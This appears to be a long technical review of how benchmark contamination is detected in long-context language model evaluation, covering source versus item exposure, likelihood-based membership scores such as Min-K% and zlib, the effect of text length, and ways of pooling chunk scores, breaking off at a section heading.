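# Detecting Benchmark Contamination in Long-Context Evaluation

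## Contamination and the parts of a long-context test item

Benchmark contamination occurs when some or all of a benchmark's test material appears in the training data of the language model being tested. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and people read its score as a measure of what a model can do with material it has not seen. If the model saw the material in training, the score partly measures memory. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) count more than 50 techniques for detecting contamination in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*.

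Researchers developed most of those techniques on short texts, such as exam questions or news paragraphs. In a long-context benchmark, the model reads a whole novel, a set of papers or a code repository and then answers questions about it. It is not obvious what it means for a model to have "seen" an item of that size.

### The basic terms

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. It is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one, so "unforgettable" might become "un", "forget" and "table". The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. A novel of 100,000 tokens fits into a window of 128,000 and leaves room for a question.

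A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum or average of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, their log-likelihoods are −0.69 and −2.08, which sum to −2.77 and average −1.39. Values nearer zero mean the model predicted the text better.

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, for instance by checking whether a novel's first chapter has a suspiciously high log-likelihood. A text that was in the training data is a member, and one that was not is a non-member. (The phrase "membership inference against long-context models" also names a different problem, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Long-Context Large Language Models*,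 study: finding out which documents are in a model's current prompt.)

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) defines a model M as having seen a text x if its training data contains some text x′ for which b(x, x′) = 1, where b is the researcher's own rule for when two texts count as the same. The choice of b matters a lot for a novel, though hardly at all for a one-line exam question. The training data may contain another edition of the novel, a copy with two chapters missing, or thirty pages of quotation in a critical essay, and b determines, before any detector runs, which of these count as the model having seen the novel.

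The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member. If two members score 5 and 3 and two non-members score 4 and 2, the member scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

### Document, question and answer

*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 21 long-text datasets, describes each item as an input I, a context C and an answer A. For question answering, these are the question, the document and the reference answer. The parts can differ greatly in length, as they do in NarrativeQA, a much-reused benchmark built from books and film scripts (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*). Stories in its training portion average about 62,500 tokens, while its questions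 average 9.8 and its answers 4.7, so the average story is over 4,000 times as long as the average question and answer combined.

The input of a long-context test item combines a document and a question, and the document may have been on the web for twenty years before anybody wrote the question. Surveys usually divide contamination into two kinds without separating these parts. Ravaut and colleagues, for example, distinguish input contamination, where only the input leaked, from input-plus-label contamination, where the answer leaked too. A more useful split for long-context items is between source exposure, where the model trained on the document but not necessarily on the benchmark's questions or answers, and item exposure, where it trained on the question and its answer, with or without the document.

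### One novel and four training histories

A long-context test item might pair a 100,000-token public-domain novel with the question "Who burned the letter addressed to Clara?" and the reference answer "her brother". The question and answer together come to about a dozen tokens.

A model may have trained on the novel but on nothing connected with the question. Developers have tended to treat this case as acceptable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, flagged more than 90% of the examples in three reading-comprehension datasets as potentially contaminated. In every overlap checked by hand, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. The paper concluded that such a model gains some background but could not have memorized the answer to any particular question. *Latxa* (2024), the report on a Basque language model, also leaves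 such items out of its contamination count.

This reasoning is incomplete because the passage in a reading-comprehension test contains the answer, or enough to work it out. A model that retained the chapter with the letter can name Clara's brother without reading the passage, but retaining only the setting and prose style would not be enough. Source exposure can therefore add nothing to the score on a question or earn full marks, and knowing that it happened is not enough to tell which. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) warned that test inputs can cause problems even when they leak without their labels.

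The cleanest measurement comes from a machine translation study, *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou et al., 2025), which planted test examples in the training data of models with one billion and eight billion parameters. Planting source sentences together with their reference translations raised the larger model's BLEU score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, by up to 30 points. Planting only the sources or only the translations gave smaller and less consistent gains. The source-only result probably understates the danger of exposure to a novel's text, because a novel contains the answers to questions about it, while a French sentence does not contain its English translation.

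A model that never saw a novel may still have seen a summary of it in an encyclopedia or study guide. Strictly speaking, no part of the test item has leaked, but the model's score can still rise because benchmark questions tend to be about plot, which is what summaries cover. NarrativeQA's annotators wrote their questions and answers from Wikipedia summaries averaging about 650 tokens and never saw the full stories. About 44% of the answers appear word for word in the summaries, compared with 30% in the stories, so for this benchmark, having seen the summary may well help a model more than having seen the full story. *SagaScale* (2026), a newer benchmark of full-length novels, also uses outside material such as community-written summaries to create its questions, and acknowledges the risk that models answer from memory.

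*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) cites a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only a film's title and release date, answered 66.3% of questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For their own benchmark, the researchers removed 151 questions and kept 628 to bring accuracy from title and date alone down to chance. The models did well on common talking points such as symbolism and much less well on specific visual details. The same is probably true of the novel. A summary would help with a question about the burned letter if the letter drives the plot, but not with one about the colour of the sealing wax.

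In the third history, the model trained on the question with its answer but never saw the novel. This is item exposure. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large evaluation suite, takes its NarrativeQA summaries and question–answer pairs from a public GitHub repository, where a web crawler could also find them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large text collections, found other routes, including later quizzes that borrow from a benchmark, and blogs and papers that quote an entry as an example. NarrativeQA's own paper prints a question about *Ghostbusters II* together with its answer.

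Item exposure looks like the most damaging kind of contamination, but a model that saw an answer in training may not produce it later. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) separated the two experimentally, using 2,048 small database and Python tasks, each with four options and a correct choice that depended on an arbitrary private fact. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of add-on weights) on the facts for different halves of the tasks, so that every task had one adapter that had seen its fact and one that had not. Accuracy was about 25%, or chance, without exposure and 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher with it, even though each fact appeared in 64 training examples. Most of the gain remained when the task was paraphrased. The figures do not carry over to novels, because the tasks are short and Singh chose the adapters' strength, but they show that whether a model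 saw an item and how much its score rose are separate questions.

In the last history, the model saw the novel, question and answer together. The translation experiment suggests that this inflates scores most. Some long-context training recipes now produce records in this format, though with their own questions. *TrajLong* (2026) places a long context once, follows it with a series of questions and answers, and trains the model on all of it. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a training stage of about 34 billion tokens that includes academic papers and financial reports with machine-written questions about them. If such a mix included a benchmark's document, the model would have been trained on that document with different questions, some of them perhaps very close to the benchmark's. This case falls between source exposure and item exposure.

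### Why a detector for one case misses another

Each history leaves its traces in a different place.

| What the model trained on | Where traces may appear | Where an auditor may find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The novel | Log-likelihood of the novel's text; a search of the training data for its passages | A search for the question; a test of whether the model can complete the question |
| A summary | Correct answers with the novel withheld; a search for summaries | Log-likelihood of the novel; a search for the novel or the question |
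| Question and answer | A search for the question; the model's ability to complete it | Log-likelihood averaged over the whole item; a search for the novel |
| All of these | Any of the above | Tests too weak to pick up what the model retained |

As an example of the third row, suppose item exposure raised the log-likelihood of each of the dozen question and answer tokens by 2, a large change. Averaged over all 100,012 tokens in the item, the increase would be 0.00024, which no detector could distinguish from ordinary variation between novels. An auditor can avoid this dilution by scoring only the question and answer, but then learns nothing about the novel.

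Contamination detectors give different results even on short items. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied two detectors to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A web search for the questions' wording found the most contamination in professional and humanities subjects, while a test of the models' behaviour found the most in science and mathematics.

Precautions against contamination can also miss parts of a test item. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish direct from derivative contamination by whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. Withholding it would have kept the question about Clara's letter out of the training data, but not the novel or a summary that predated the question. On this view, a benchmark with secret questions about public books is contaminated from the day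 it is created.

### Why long-context benchmarks are so exposed

High-quality long documents are in limited supply, and benchmark builders get them from the same sources as model developers.

Much of the test material is old. LongBench took six of its 21 datasets directly from earlier work and adapted ten from earlier datasets; only five were new. It includes NarrativeQA, whose books come from Project Gutenberg, the free online library of mostly out-of-copyright works, as well as three datasets built on Wikipedia and two on code from GitHub. With one exception, Bai and colleagues took items from the older datasets' test portions, since models might have trained on the training portions. This is a sensible guard against item exposure, but the novels behind a test portion are just as public as those behind a training portion. Other long-context benchmarks use similar sources. *A Survey on Transformer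 Context Extension* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of eleven such benchmarks, ten of which draw on literature or Wikipedia.

In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) counted the training tokens available in documents of at least 64,000 tokens. Code repositories, with each repository's files joined into one document, supplied 98.8 billion, books 33.2 billion and papers from the arXiv preprint server 5.2 billion. Wikipedia, whose articles are short, supplied only 0.1 billion. An equal mix of books and repositories gave the best long-context results, so developers have good reason to train on the same kinds of text that the benchmarks use.

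Recent training sets are larger. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a long-document collection of over 600 billion tokens built around scientific PDFs, about 12,000 of them longer than a million tokens. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) offers 242 billion tokens of books from Harvard Library's collections. *OctoLong* (2026) lists 90,000 papers in its data, with their abstracts as summaries, so each document appears in training alongside its summary. None of this shows that a particular model saw a particular test document, but for a well-known public-domain novel, it is safer to assume source exposure until someone shows otherwise.

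### What an auditor can get at

Which methods an auditor can use depends on access, and there are three levels of it.

An auditor who has the training data can search it for the novel, the summary and the question, by exact match or a looser measure of similarity. Only this level of access gives evidence about the data rather than the model's behaviour. Such access is rare. When Fu and colleagues checked ten leading models in October 2024, none of the developers had disclosed what their models were trained on.

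An auditor with access to token probabilities can compute a text's log-likelihood. Some methods use this score alone, while others compare it with the score of an altered copy or with a second model's score for the same text. The auditor can compute all of these scores when the model weights are downloadable. A commercial interface may return probabilities only for the tokens the model generates, which is not enough to score a novel that the auditor supplies.

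When a model returns only text, as most closed models do, the auditor has to draw out the evidence by prompting. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design as a "hook" in the prompt that guides the model, plus a change to the text that separates memory from plausible guessing. The auditor might blank out Clara's name in a passage and ask for it, or show one genuine paragraph among three paraphrases and ask which is the original. Text output also allows tests that examine the score directly, without first testing membership. The auditor can ask about the letter without supplying the novel, alter the question or the novel, as in *LastingBench* (2025), or switch to recently published novels, as Karpinska, Thai and colleagues did in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024).

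## Likelihood scores on long texts

An auditor who can obtain token probabilities can combine them into a membership score, a single number per text to compare with a threshold. Five such scores recur in the literature, and researchers developed them on passages of a few hundred tokens or fewer. The same formulas can be applied to a whole novel, but at that length different factors determine the score.

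### The formulas and their assumptions

The simplest score is the average loss, which is the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e to the power L and ranks texts in the same order. Fu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that seen texts reach some threshold of probability and unseen texts do not. This is a problem because texts differ in difficulty. A standard software licence has a much lower loss than an experimental novel, whatever the model trained on.

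Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) introduced two corrections for difficulty in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which searched for memorized text in GPT-2. They had the model generate text, ranked the output and checked 1,800 candidates, of which over 600 were verbatim copies of training data. They also observed that training examples do not have noticeably lower losses than other text on average, although the model memorizes certain examples. Memorizing some examples is enough for a search to work, since it needs only the best few candidates from a large pool. But an auditor must decide whether the model was trained on one given novel, which may be among the many that left little trace.

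One of the corrections uses zlib, a common compression program. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes a text's size in bits after compression as a measure of how much information it contains. The score is

Zlib score = loss of x / compressed size of x

and the assumption is that a text much easier for the model than its compressed size would suggest is one the model has seen. Published versions differ in a way that hardly matters until texts vary in length. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, put the log-likelihood of the whole text on top, while *Bag of Tricks* uses perplexity, which comes from the average. Take two equally predictable novels of 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. Their total losses and compressed sizes both differ by a factor of four, so the first version scores them alike.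 The version with perplexity gives the longer novel a quarter of the shorter one's score, and an auditor would take it for the likelier member simply because it is long.

The other correction subtracts the loss of a second model, the reference:

Reference score = L_target(x) − L_reference(x)

Subtracting the reference model's score from the target model's removes the difficulty that a text poses for both. This assumes the reference model has not seen the text, which is hard to guarantee for a famous novel. For each target model, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, used a smaller reference model trained on the same data, such as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for the 65-billion one. The average AUROC was 0.66, against 0.67 for plain loss. Both models had trained on the texts in question, so the subtraction probably cancelled much of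 the gain from exposure.

Koike and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer scores of this kind. They prove that, under idealized conditions, the best possible membership score is the ratio P_M(x)/P_Q(x), where P_M is the probability of the text under the model and P_Q its probability in human writing generally. Nobody knows P_Q, so these scores use a reference model or zlib in its place. The proof assumes unlimited model capacity and a perfect fit to the training data. As they acknowledge, language models usually train on their data in a single pass, and other scores may then do better.

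Shi and colleagues took a different route with Min-K%, which ignores most of the text. It averages the log-likelihood of only the least likely k percent of tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E tokens in the lowest k percent

Min-K% is based on the assumption that an unseen text tends to contain a few outlier words to which the model gives very low probability, and that a seen text is less likely to contain them. Its developers tried values of k from 10 to 50 on one LLaMA model, found that 20 worked best and used it throughout. A known weakness, pointed out in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), is that Min-K% tends to flag unseen text made of common words as seen.

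Min-K%++ addresses this by asking whether a token was unlikely compared with the alternatives at that position. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the score for one token as

z = (log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the whole vocabulary at that position, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The text's score is the average of the lowest k percent of these values. Suppose the actual token had a probability of 0.1. If the model had put the other 0.9 on a single word, z is −3. If it had spread the 0.9 over eighteen words at 0.05 each, the actual token was the model's best guess, and z is +3. Min-K% treats the two cases as identical. The price is that the auditor needs the probabilities of the entire vocabulary at every position, which commercial interfaces rarely provide.

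### The lengths behind the published results

Most results for these scores come from WikiMIA, a benchmark Shi and colleagues built from Wikipedia pages about events. Members are pages from before 2017, and non-members are pages created after the start of 2023. The researchers cut the pages to 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens. Min-K% averaged an AUROC of 0.72 across five models, and detection improved with length for all the scores they compared.

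Their test on books also used short extracts. They drew 100 random 512-word snippets from each of 100 books. Half the books were ones ChatGPT was known to have memorized, and half were first published in 2023. With GPT-3, Min-K% reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the snippets, and plain loss reached 0.84. The Min-K% result is the most encouraging published figure for auditing a benchmark of novels, but a 512-word snippet is under one percent of a 100,000-token book. The two groups of books also differed in age and fame, not just in whether they were in the training data.

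Newer work has kept to similar lengths. *Gap-K%* (2026) uses WikiMIA's length splits and the MIMIR benchmark to test a score that builds on the gap between the model's top prediction and the actual token. MIMIR draws its members and non-members from the training and test portions of the Pile, a large public training collection.

### A leaked question inside a long item

A leaked question and answer barely change the average log-likelihood per token when the average also covers a whole novel. If the question and answer total 60 tokens, the novel has 100,000, and exposure raised the log-likelihood of each of the 60 tokens by 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the average rises by 60 × 0.5 / 100,060, or about 0.0003 nats.

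Min-K% has the same problem, even though it discards four-fifths of the text. With k at 20, it keeps the 20,012 least likely of the 100,060 tokens. If the question and answer are about as predictable as the rest of the item, about 12 of their tokens are in that set, so they make up the same proportion of it as of the full text. Raising the log-probability of each of those tokens by 0.5 moves the score by at most 12 × 0.5 / 20,012, which is again 0.0003.

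The remaining 20,000 tokens are probably a mixture of characters' names on first appearance, opening words of dialogue, unusual vocabulary and scanning errors. Min-K% was based on an assumption about "a few outlier words", and it does select only six tokens from a 32-token passage. If memorization raises the log-likelihood of one surprising name among those six by 3, the score rises by 0.5, compared with 0.00015 if the name is one of 20,012 selected tokens. An auditor could reduce k until the method again selected only ten or twenty tokens, but the least likely tokens in a whole book may well be misprints, in which case the score would reflect the edition more than the model's training.

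### A document the model has seen

The case for likelihood scores is stronger when the language model trained on the document itself, because every token may then carry a little evidence. How much that helps depends on what else varies between documents, as the simple statistical model below shows. Its numbers are illustrative, and it assumes that tokens are independent, which real tokens are not.

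Let d be the average gain in log-likelihood per token from having seen the document, s the random variation from token to token, and t the variation in average difficulty from document to document. The separation between members and non-members, measured in standard deviations, is then

separation = d / √(t² + s²/n)

As the number of tokens n grows, the token noise s²/n shrinks towards zero, but t² does not change. Scoring more of a hard novel therefore gives the auditor a more precise estimate of its difficulty, but does not reveal whether the model was trained on it.

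In this example, d = 0.02 and s = 2. The value of t might be 0.2 for plain loss, or 0.02 after comparison with a very good reference model. If the scores are normally distributed, each separation also implies an AUROC.

| Tokens | Separation, t = 0.2 | AUROC | Separation, t = 0.02 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.075 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
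| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Making the input almost 800 times as long barely improves detection with plain loss, but with the good reference it turns a useless detector into a moderately useful one. Even with the good reference, the AUROC eventually levels off because the separation can never exceed d/t, which is 1 here. Correlation between tokens would slow the improvement further. If 100,000 real tokens carried only as much independent information as 10,000, the AUROC would be 0.69.

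Published measurements offer a rough check on these values. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity on the first 200 tokens of arXiv papers, using Pythia-6.9B, an openly documented model. The average was 7.9 for papers in the training data and 8.0 for unseen ones, with standard deviations of 3.7 and 3.6. If perplexities are roughly lognormal, the spread in average loss is about 0.44, and token noise of the assumed size would explain only a small part of it. So t = 0.2 may be too small, even within one type of document, which would make plain loss look more reliable than it is. The assumed gain is harder to check for pretraining. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of about 0.06 nats per token between training texts and unseen ones, for a model fine-tuned with three passes over the same 10,000 texts.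 A gain of 0.02 from pretraining, where a document may appear only once, is therefore not a pessimistic guess.

*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) formally analyzes this averaging for text that a model generates itself. It compares the log-perplexity of long strings from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B with the average entropy of the model's own predictions, which measures how uncertain the model was as it generated the string. For someone auditing a human-written novel, the lesson is that an average over a long text can converge very precisely on a value that reflects how predictable the text is.

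If an auditor suspects contamination of the question and answer, removing the document makes it much easier to detect. With the earlier values (a gain of 0.5 over 60 tokens, s = 2 and t = 0.2), the formula gives a separation of 1.5 and an AUROC of 0.86 without the document. Over the full 100,060-token item, the separation is 0.0015 and the AUROC is 0.500.

### Prediction with more context than in training

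All five scores use the probability of a token given all the text before it, but the model may never have predicted the token from that much text in training. Developers split training documents into fixed-length windows, and the model predicts each token only from earlier tokens in the same window. The Pythia models, for example, trained on windows of 2,048 tokens, so a 100,000-token novel would have been split into about 49 windows. Such a model would have learned to predict the novel's 50,000th token from at most 2,047 earlier tokens. An auditor who feeds the whole novel to a long-context model gets the probability of that token given all 49,999 earlier tokens.

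Even long-context models may have been trained on a long text only in pieces, because developers typically do most of the training on shorter windows and add long ones towards the end. The training data may have included every page of a novel without page 1 and page 200 ever appearing in the same window. We don't know whether training on page 200 still raises its likelihood when the preceding 199 pages are in the context. The mismatch between training and scoring windows follows from how training works, but its effect on membership scores is an inference.

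A long preceding text may also make unseen passages easier to predict. By the middle of a novel, the context contains the characters' names, the setting and the author's habits, which a model can use whether or not it trained on the book. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) provides the nearest evidence. It measured how uncertain GPT-2 models were about each successive word, given the document so far. On news text there was no consistent pattern, as uncertainty sometimes fell through the document and sometimes rose and then fell. News articles are short and GPT-2's window holds only 1,024 tokens, so extending the finding to a 100,000-token novel is again an inference. If later text does become more predictable, having trained on the book can improve the predictions less.

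This would also affect the corrections for difficulty. Zlib detects repetition only within the last 32 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 tokens of English, so it cannot account for a long-context model's use of a phrase from 50,000 tokens earlier. A reference model with a short context window has the same limitation. The target model would then look unusually good at predicting any book that repeats itself over long distances, including books that were not in its training data.

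A leaked answer is harder to detect when the model is given the document, because the document already makes the answer likely. Suppose that a model with no exposure gives the reference answer a probability of 0.05 when it is given only the question, and 0.8 when it is given the document first. Exposure could raise the log-likelihood by up to 3 nats without the document, but by only 0.22 with it. An auditor looking for a leaked answer should therefore score it without the document, unless there is reason to think that the model trained on the two together.

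The natural remedy for the document itself is to score it in windows about as long as those used in training, starting each with an empty context. However, the auditor will seldom know where the training windows began, and will have dozens of weak scores to combine.

### Measurements of the effect of length

Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) ran the broadest test of text length in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*. They tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using texts from the Pile's training portion as members and texts from its held-out portions as non-members. They sorted the texts by length, either into 100-token bands up to 1,000 tokens or into ten bands suited to each domain. Across all combinations of band, domain, model and random seed, they ran 4,860 experiments for each detection method.

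For most methods, AUROC rose with length. The average rank correlation between AUROC and length across legal texts, web pages and code was 0.56 for Min-K%++, 0.29 for Min-K%, 0.23 for zlib and 0.17 for plain loss. It was −0.18 for SaMIA, which samples continuations of a text instead of scoring it and could be run only up to 500 tokens. The correlation for Min-K%++ also depended heavily on the type of text. With texts cut to length, it was 0.81 for legal documents and 0.33 for code.

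A correlation of 0.56 means that the scores rose fairly consistently, but they were still low, with most AUROCs in the study between 0.50 and 0.52. Min-K%++ exceeded 0.55 more often than any other method, but only in 8.4% of its experiments, and its best result was 0.63. Fu and colleagues found no useful trend for perplexity on pretraining data. On YouTube subtitles, the AUROCs were 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 when they scored the first 50, 100 and 200 tokens.

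Perplexity behaves differently on fine-tuned models. On one medical dataset used for fine-tuning, Fu and colleagues found that its AUROC rose from 0.63 at 50 tokens to 0.95 at 100 and 0.99 at 200. They attribute this to the opening tokens of each record, which served as a prompt that the model did not learn to predict. The same would apply to a long-context training record in which a novel serves as the prompt and the model learns only to produce the answers. The novel would have been in the training data, but no training step would have directly raised its log-likelihood.

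The window-based attack of Chen, Du and colleagues improves most clearly with text length. It compares a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, which is close to an ideal reference. The attack slides a short window along the text and records, at each position, whether the fine-tuned model has the lower loss within the window, rather than averaging the differences in loss over the whole text. The membership score is the share of windows where the fine-tuned model has the lower loss, averaged over ten window widths from 2 to 40 tokens.

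Counting wins in this way limits the influence of extreme tokens. About 1.8% of the differences were more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% in a normal distribution. Many of the largest differences came from terms that were common throughout the fine-tuning material and had become easier to predict in both members and non-members. The signs of membership were small and scattered, and windows of three or four tokens detected them best. With a single window width of 32 tokens, AUROC on one dataset fell from 0.83 to 0.70.

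The attack's AUROC rose from 0.606 on texts cut to 64 tokens to 0.825 at 384 tokens and 0.833 at the full 512. Plain loss stayed near 0.55 at every length. The attack's curve flattens beyond 384 tokens, though this range is narrow. If the evidence had kept growing with the square root of length, as it does for independent tokens with no difference in difficulty, the AUROC would have reached about 0.86 at 512 tokens. But between 64 and 384 tokens, the attack gained more than this rule predicts (0.825 instead of 0.745), so extrapolating from either part of the curve to a novel is unsafe.

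*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) found that the signal weakens with length. The study measured how patterns in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one, changed from layer to layer. It then trained a classifier on the measurements from known members and non-members. The results for Pythia-6.9B on WikiMIA are shown below, with the likelihood scores on the same texts.

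| AUROC | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttenMIA, layer-to-layer changes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Plain loss | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The fall is steeper when few false alarms are allowed. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, AttenMIA detected 86% of members at 32 tokens and 40% at 128. Zaree and colleagues suggest that signs of memorization are more concentrated in short texts and that longer ones add noise. The classifier probably also had fewer examples to learn from at 128 tokens, because fewer event pages are long enough. The method would be awkward to apply to a novel, since the attention weights for 100,000 tokens form a table of ten billion entries for each attention head, and a model of this size has about a thousand heads.

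### What could reconcile the results

Sorting the scores by how well they remove differences in difficulty resolves much of the disagreement. Plain loss doesn't remove them at all. With the measured gap of 0.06 and the values of s and t used above, the illustrative formula gives plain loss an AUROC of 0.55 at 64 tokens and 0.58 at 512, close to the flat line that Chen, Du and colleagues observed. The match is partly luck, because s and t were chosen for illustration. Min-K%++ adjusts each token for the difficulty of its position, and it benefited more from length than the other likelihood scores in the Pythia experiments. The window-based attack, which uses the original model for comparison, benefited even more. Without that comparison, its AUROC dropped from 0.84 to 0.57.

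An auditor of a pretrained model has no such original to compare with. Even for the fine-tuned model, replacing the true starting point, Pythia-2.8B, with the 1.4-billion-parameter version cut the attack's AUROC to 0.77, and replacing it with GPT-J-6B, a model of a different design, cut it to 0.67. A reference as good as the one assumed in the worked example would therefore be hard to find for a novel that most candidate models have probably been trained on.

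This account does not cover AttenMIA, because its classifier learns from patterns across the whole attention table and does not add up evidence token by token. It reached a near-perfect AUROC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, but the same features of the same model gave 0.61 on the Wikipedia portion of MIMIR, where members and non-members do not come from different years. Much of the WikiMIA result may therefore reflect the difference between old and new events. The same doubt applies to the improvement with length that Shi and colleagues reported, since a longer extract also contains more clues to its date.

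The longest input in any of these experiments, in the study by Chen, Han and Miyao, was 1,000 tokens, a hundredth of the length of the novel in the worked examples. They also found that the best threshold changed with the size of the model and the domain, and varied even within a domain. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, but an auditor must choose one to classify a particular text. For a novel, the auditor would have to set it using other books of similar length and difficulty whose membership is already known.

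## Combining weak evidence across chunks, documents and collections

To audit a long document, an auditor usually cuts it into chunks that fit the model's context window and computes one or more membership scores for each chunk. These scores are weak evidence individually, so the auditor combines them into a single score for the document. With Pythia's window of 2,048 tokens, a 100,000-token novel gives 49 chunks. The auditor can also pool the scores of many documents to test whether the model trained on the collection.

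How much pooling helps depends on whether the chunks come from one document or many. The illustrative formula for a single document extends to m documents:

separation = √m × d / √(t² + s²/n)

Here n is the number of tokens scored in each document, and the other symbols are as before. More chunks from the same novel reduce only the token noise, s²/n, whereas each new document also helps average out t, the variation in difficulty. With the earlier values for plain loss (d = 0.02, s = 2, t = 0.2), all 49 chunks of one novel give an AUROC of 0.53. One chunk from each of 49 novels, all seen or all unseen, gives 0.69 from the same amount of text.

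### Averaging, voting and a trained classifier

The simplest way to combine chunk scores is to average them. Averaging log-likelihoods gives nearly the same number as scoring the whole text at once, so it doesn't correct for differences in difficulty. The auditor can instead set a threshold, classify each chunk as seen or unseen, and use the share of "seen" chunks as the document's score. This voting keeps a single outlier chunk from dominating the score.

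In *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023) tried both rules on OpenLLaMA-7B, whose training data is public, using Project Gutenberg books and arXiv papers. They scored 40 passages of 128 tokens from each document with seven existing methods, including plain loss, zlib and Min-K%. No combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.56 for books or 0.57 for papers.

Meeus and colleagues did much better with a classifier that uses the whole distribution of token scores. For each token, the method subtracts the actual token's probability from that of the model's first choice, subtracts this gap from 1, and divides the result by the token's frequency in similar documents. In a passage from *The Brothers Karamazov*, the model gave "rumors" a probability of 0.088 and its first choice 0.183, so the figure before division is 0.905. The method then takes negative logarithms and sorts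 the values for the whole document into 1,000 bins. The share of tokens in each bin is the input to a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, trained on 800 members and 800 non-members.

The AUROC was 0.86 for books and 0.68 for papers. For books, it rose from 0.62 on 100-token excerpts to 0.83 on 25,000-token excerpts. The full books averaged about 112,000 tokens, so these results looked like direct evidence that membership inference works on novel-length texts.

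The evidence was unreliable because a classifier could tell the member books from the non-members without using a language model. The members had reached Project Gutenberg by February 2019, and the non-members arrived later. The researchers had restricted both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the wording of the two groups still differed. Their follow-up, *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), trained a classifier that only counted words. It separated the full books with an AUROC of 0.997, and still reached 0.889 without the first and last tenth of each book, where Gutenberg's standard notices appear. Old spellings such as "mediæval" helped distinguish the groups.

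The original method could pick up the same clues because it divides by token frequency. Frequencies vary by factors of thousands, usually far more than the figure being divided, so the histogram partly reflects the book's vocabulary. On arXiv papers from the Pile, split at random into members and non-members, four versions of the method had AUROCs between 0.485 and 0.548.

### Testing against texts known to be unseen

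Dataset inference includes a comparison with unseen texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to language models. The auditor needs a suspect set, such as passages from a published novel, and a reference set of similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as the author's unpublished drafts.

The auditor splits the suspect and reference sets into halves A and B, and uses the A halves to learn which membership scores are useful for this kind of text. Maini and colleagues computed 52 scores for every passage, many of them close variants of each other, and fitted a linear regression on the A halves to predict 0 for suspect passages and 1 for reference passages. The regression then gives each passage in the B halves a single value, and a t-test checks whether the suspect passages average lower than the reference passages. A small p-value means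 that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the two sets were otherwise alike and the model had trained on neither.

A regression on 52 scores will always separate the A halves somehow, but a chance pattern should not recur in the B halves. A real difference will recur, even if it has nothing to do with training. Maini and colleagues showed this with Min-K%, which distinguished Wikipedia pages held out from Pythia's training from pages written after 2023 with an AUROC of 0.7, although the model had seen neither group.

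Comparing the training and held-out portions of the Pile avoids this problem. With 1,000 texts from each, dataset inference on Pythia-12B gave p-values below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile. It gave none below 0.1 when both sets came from held-out text. About 100 texts were enough for more than half the parts.

### From sentences to collections of papers

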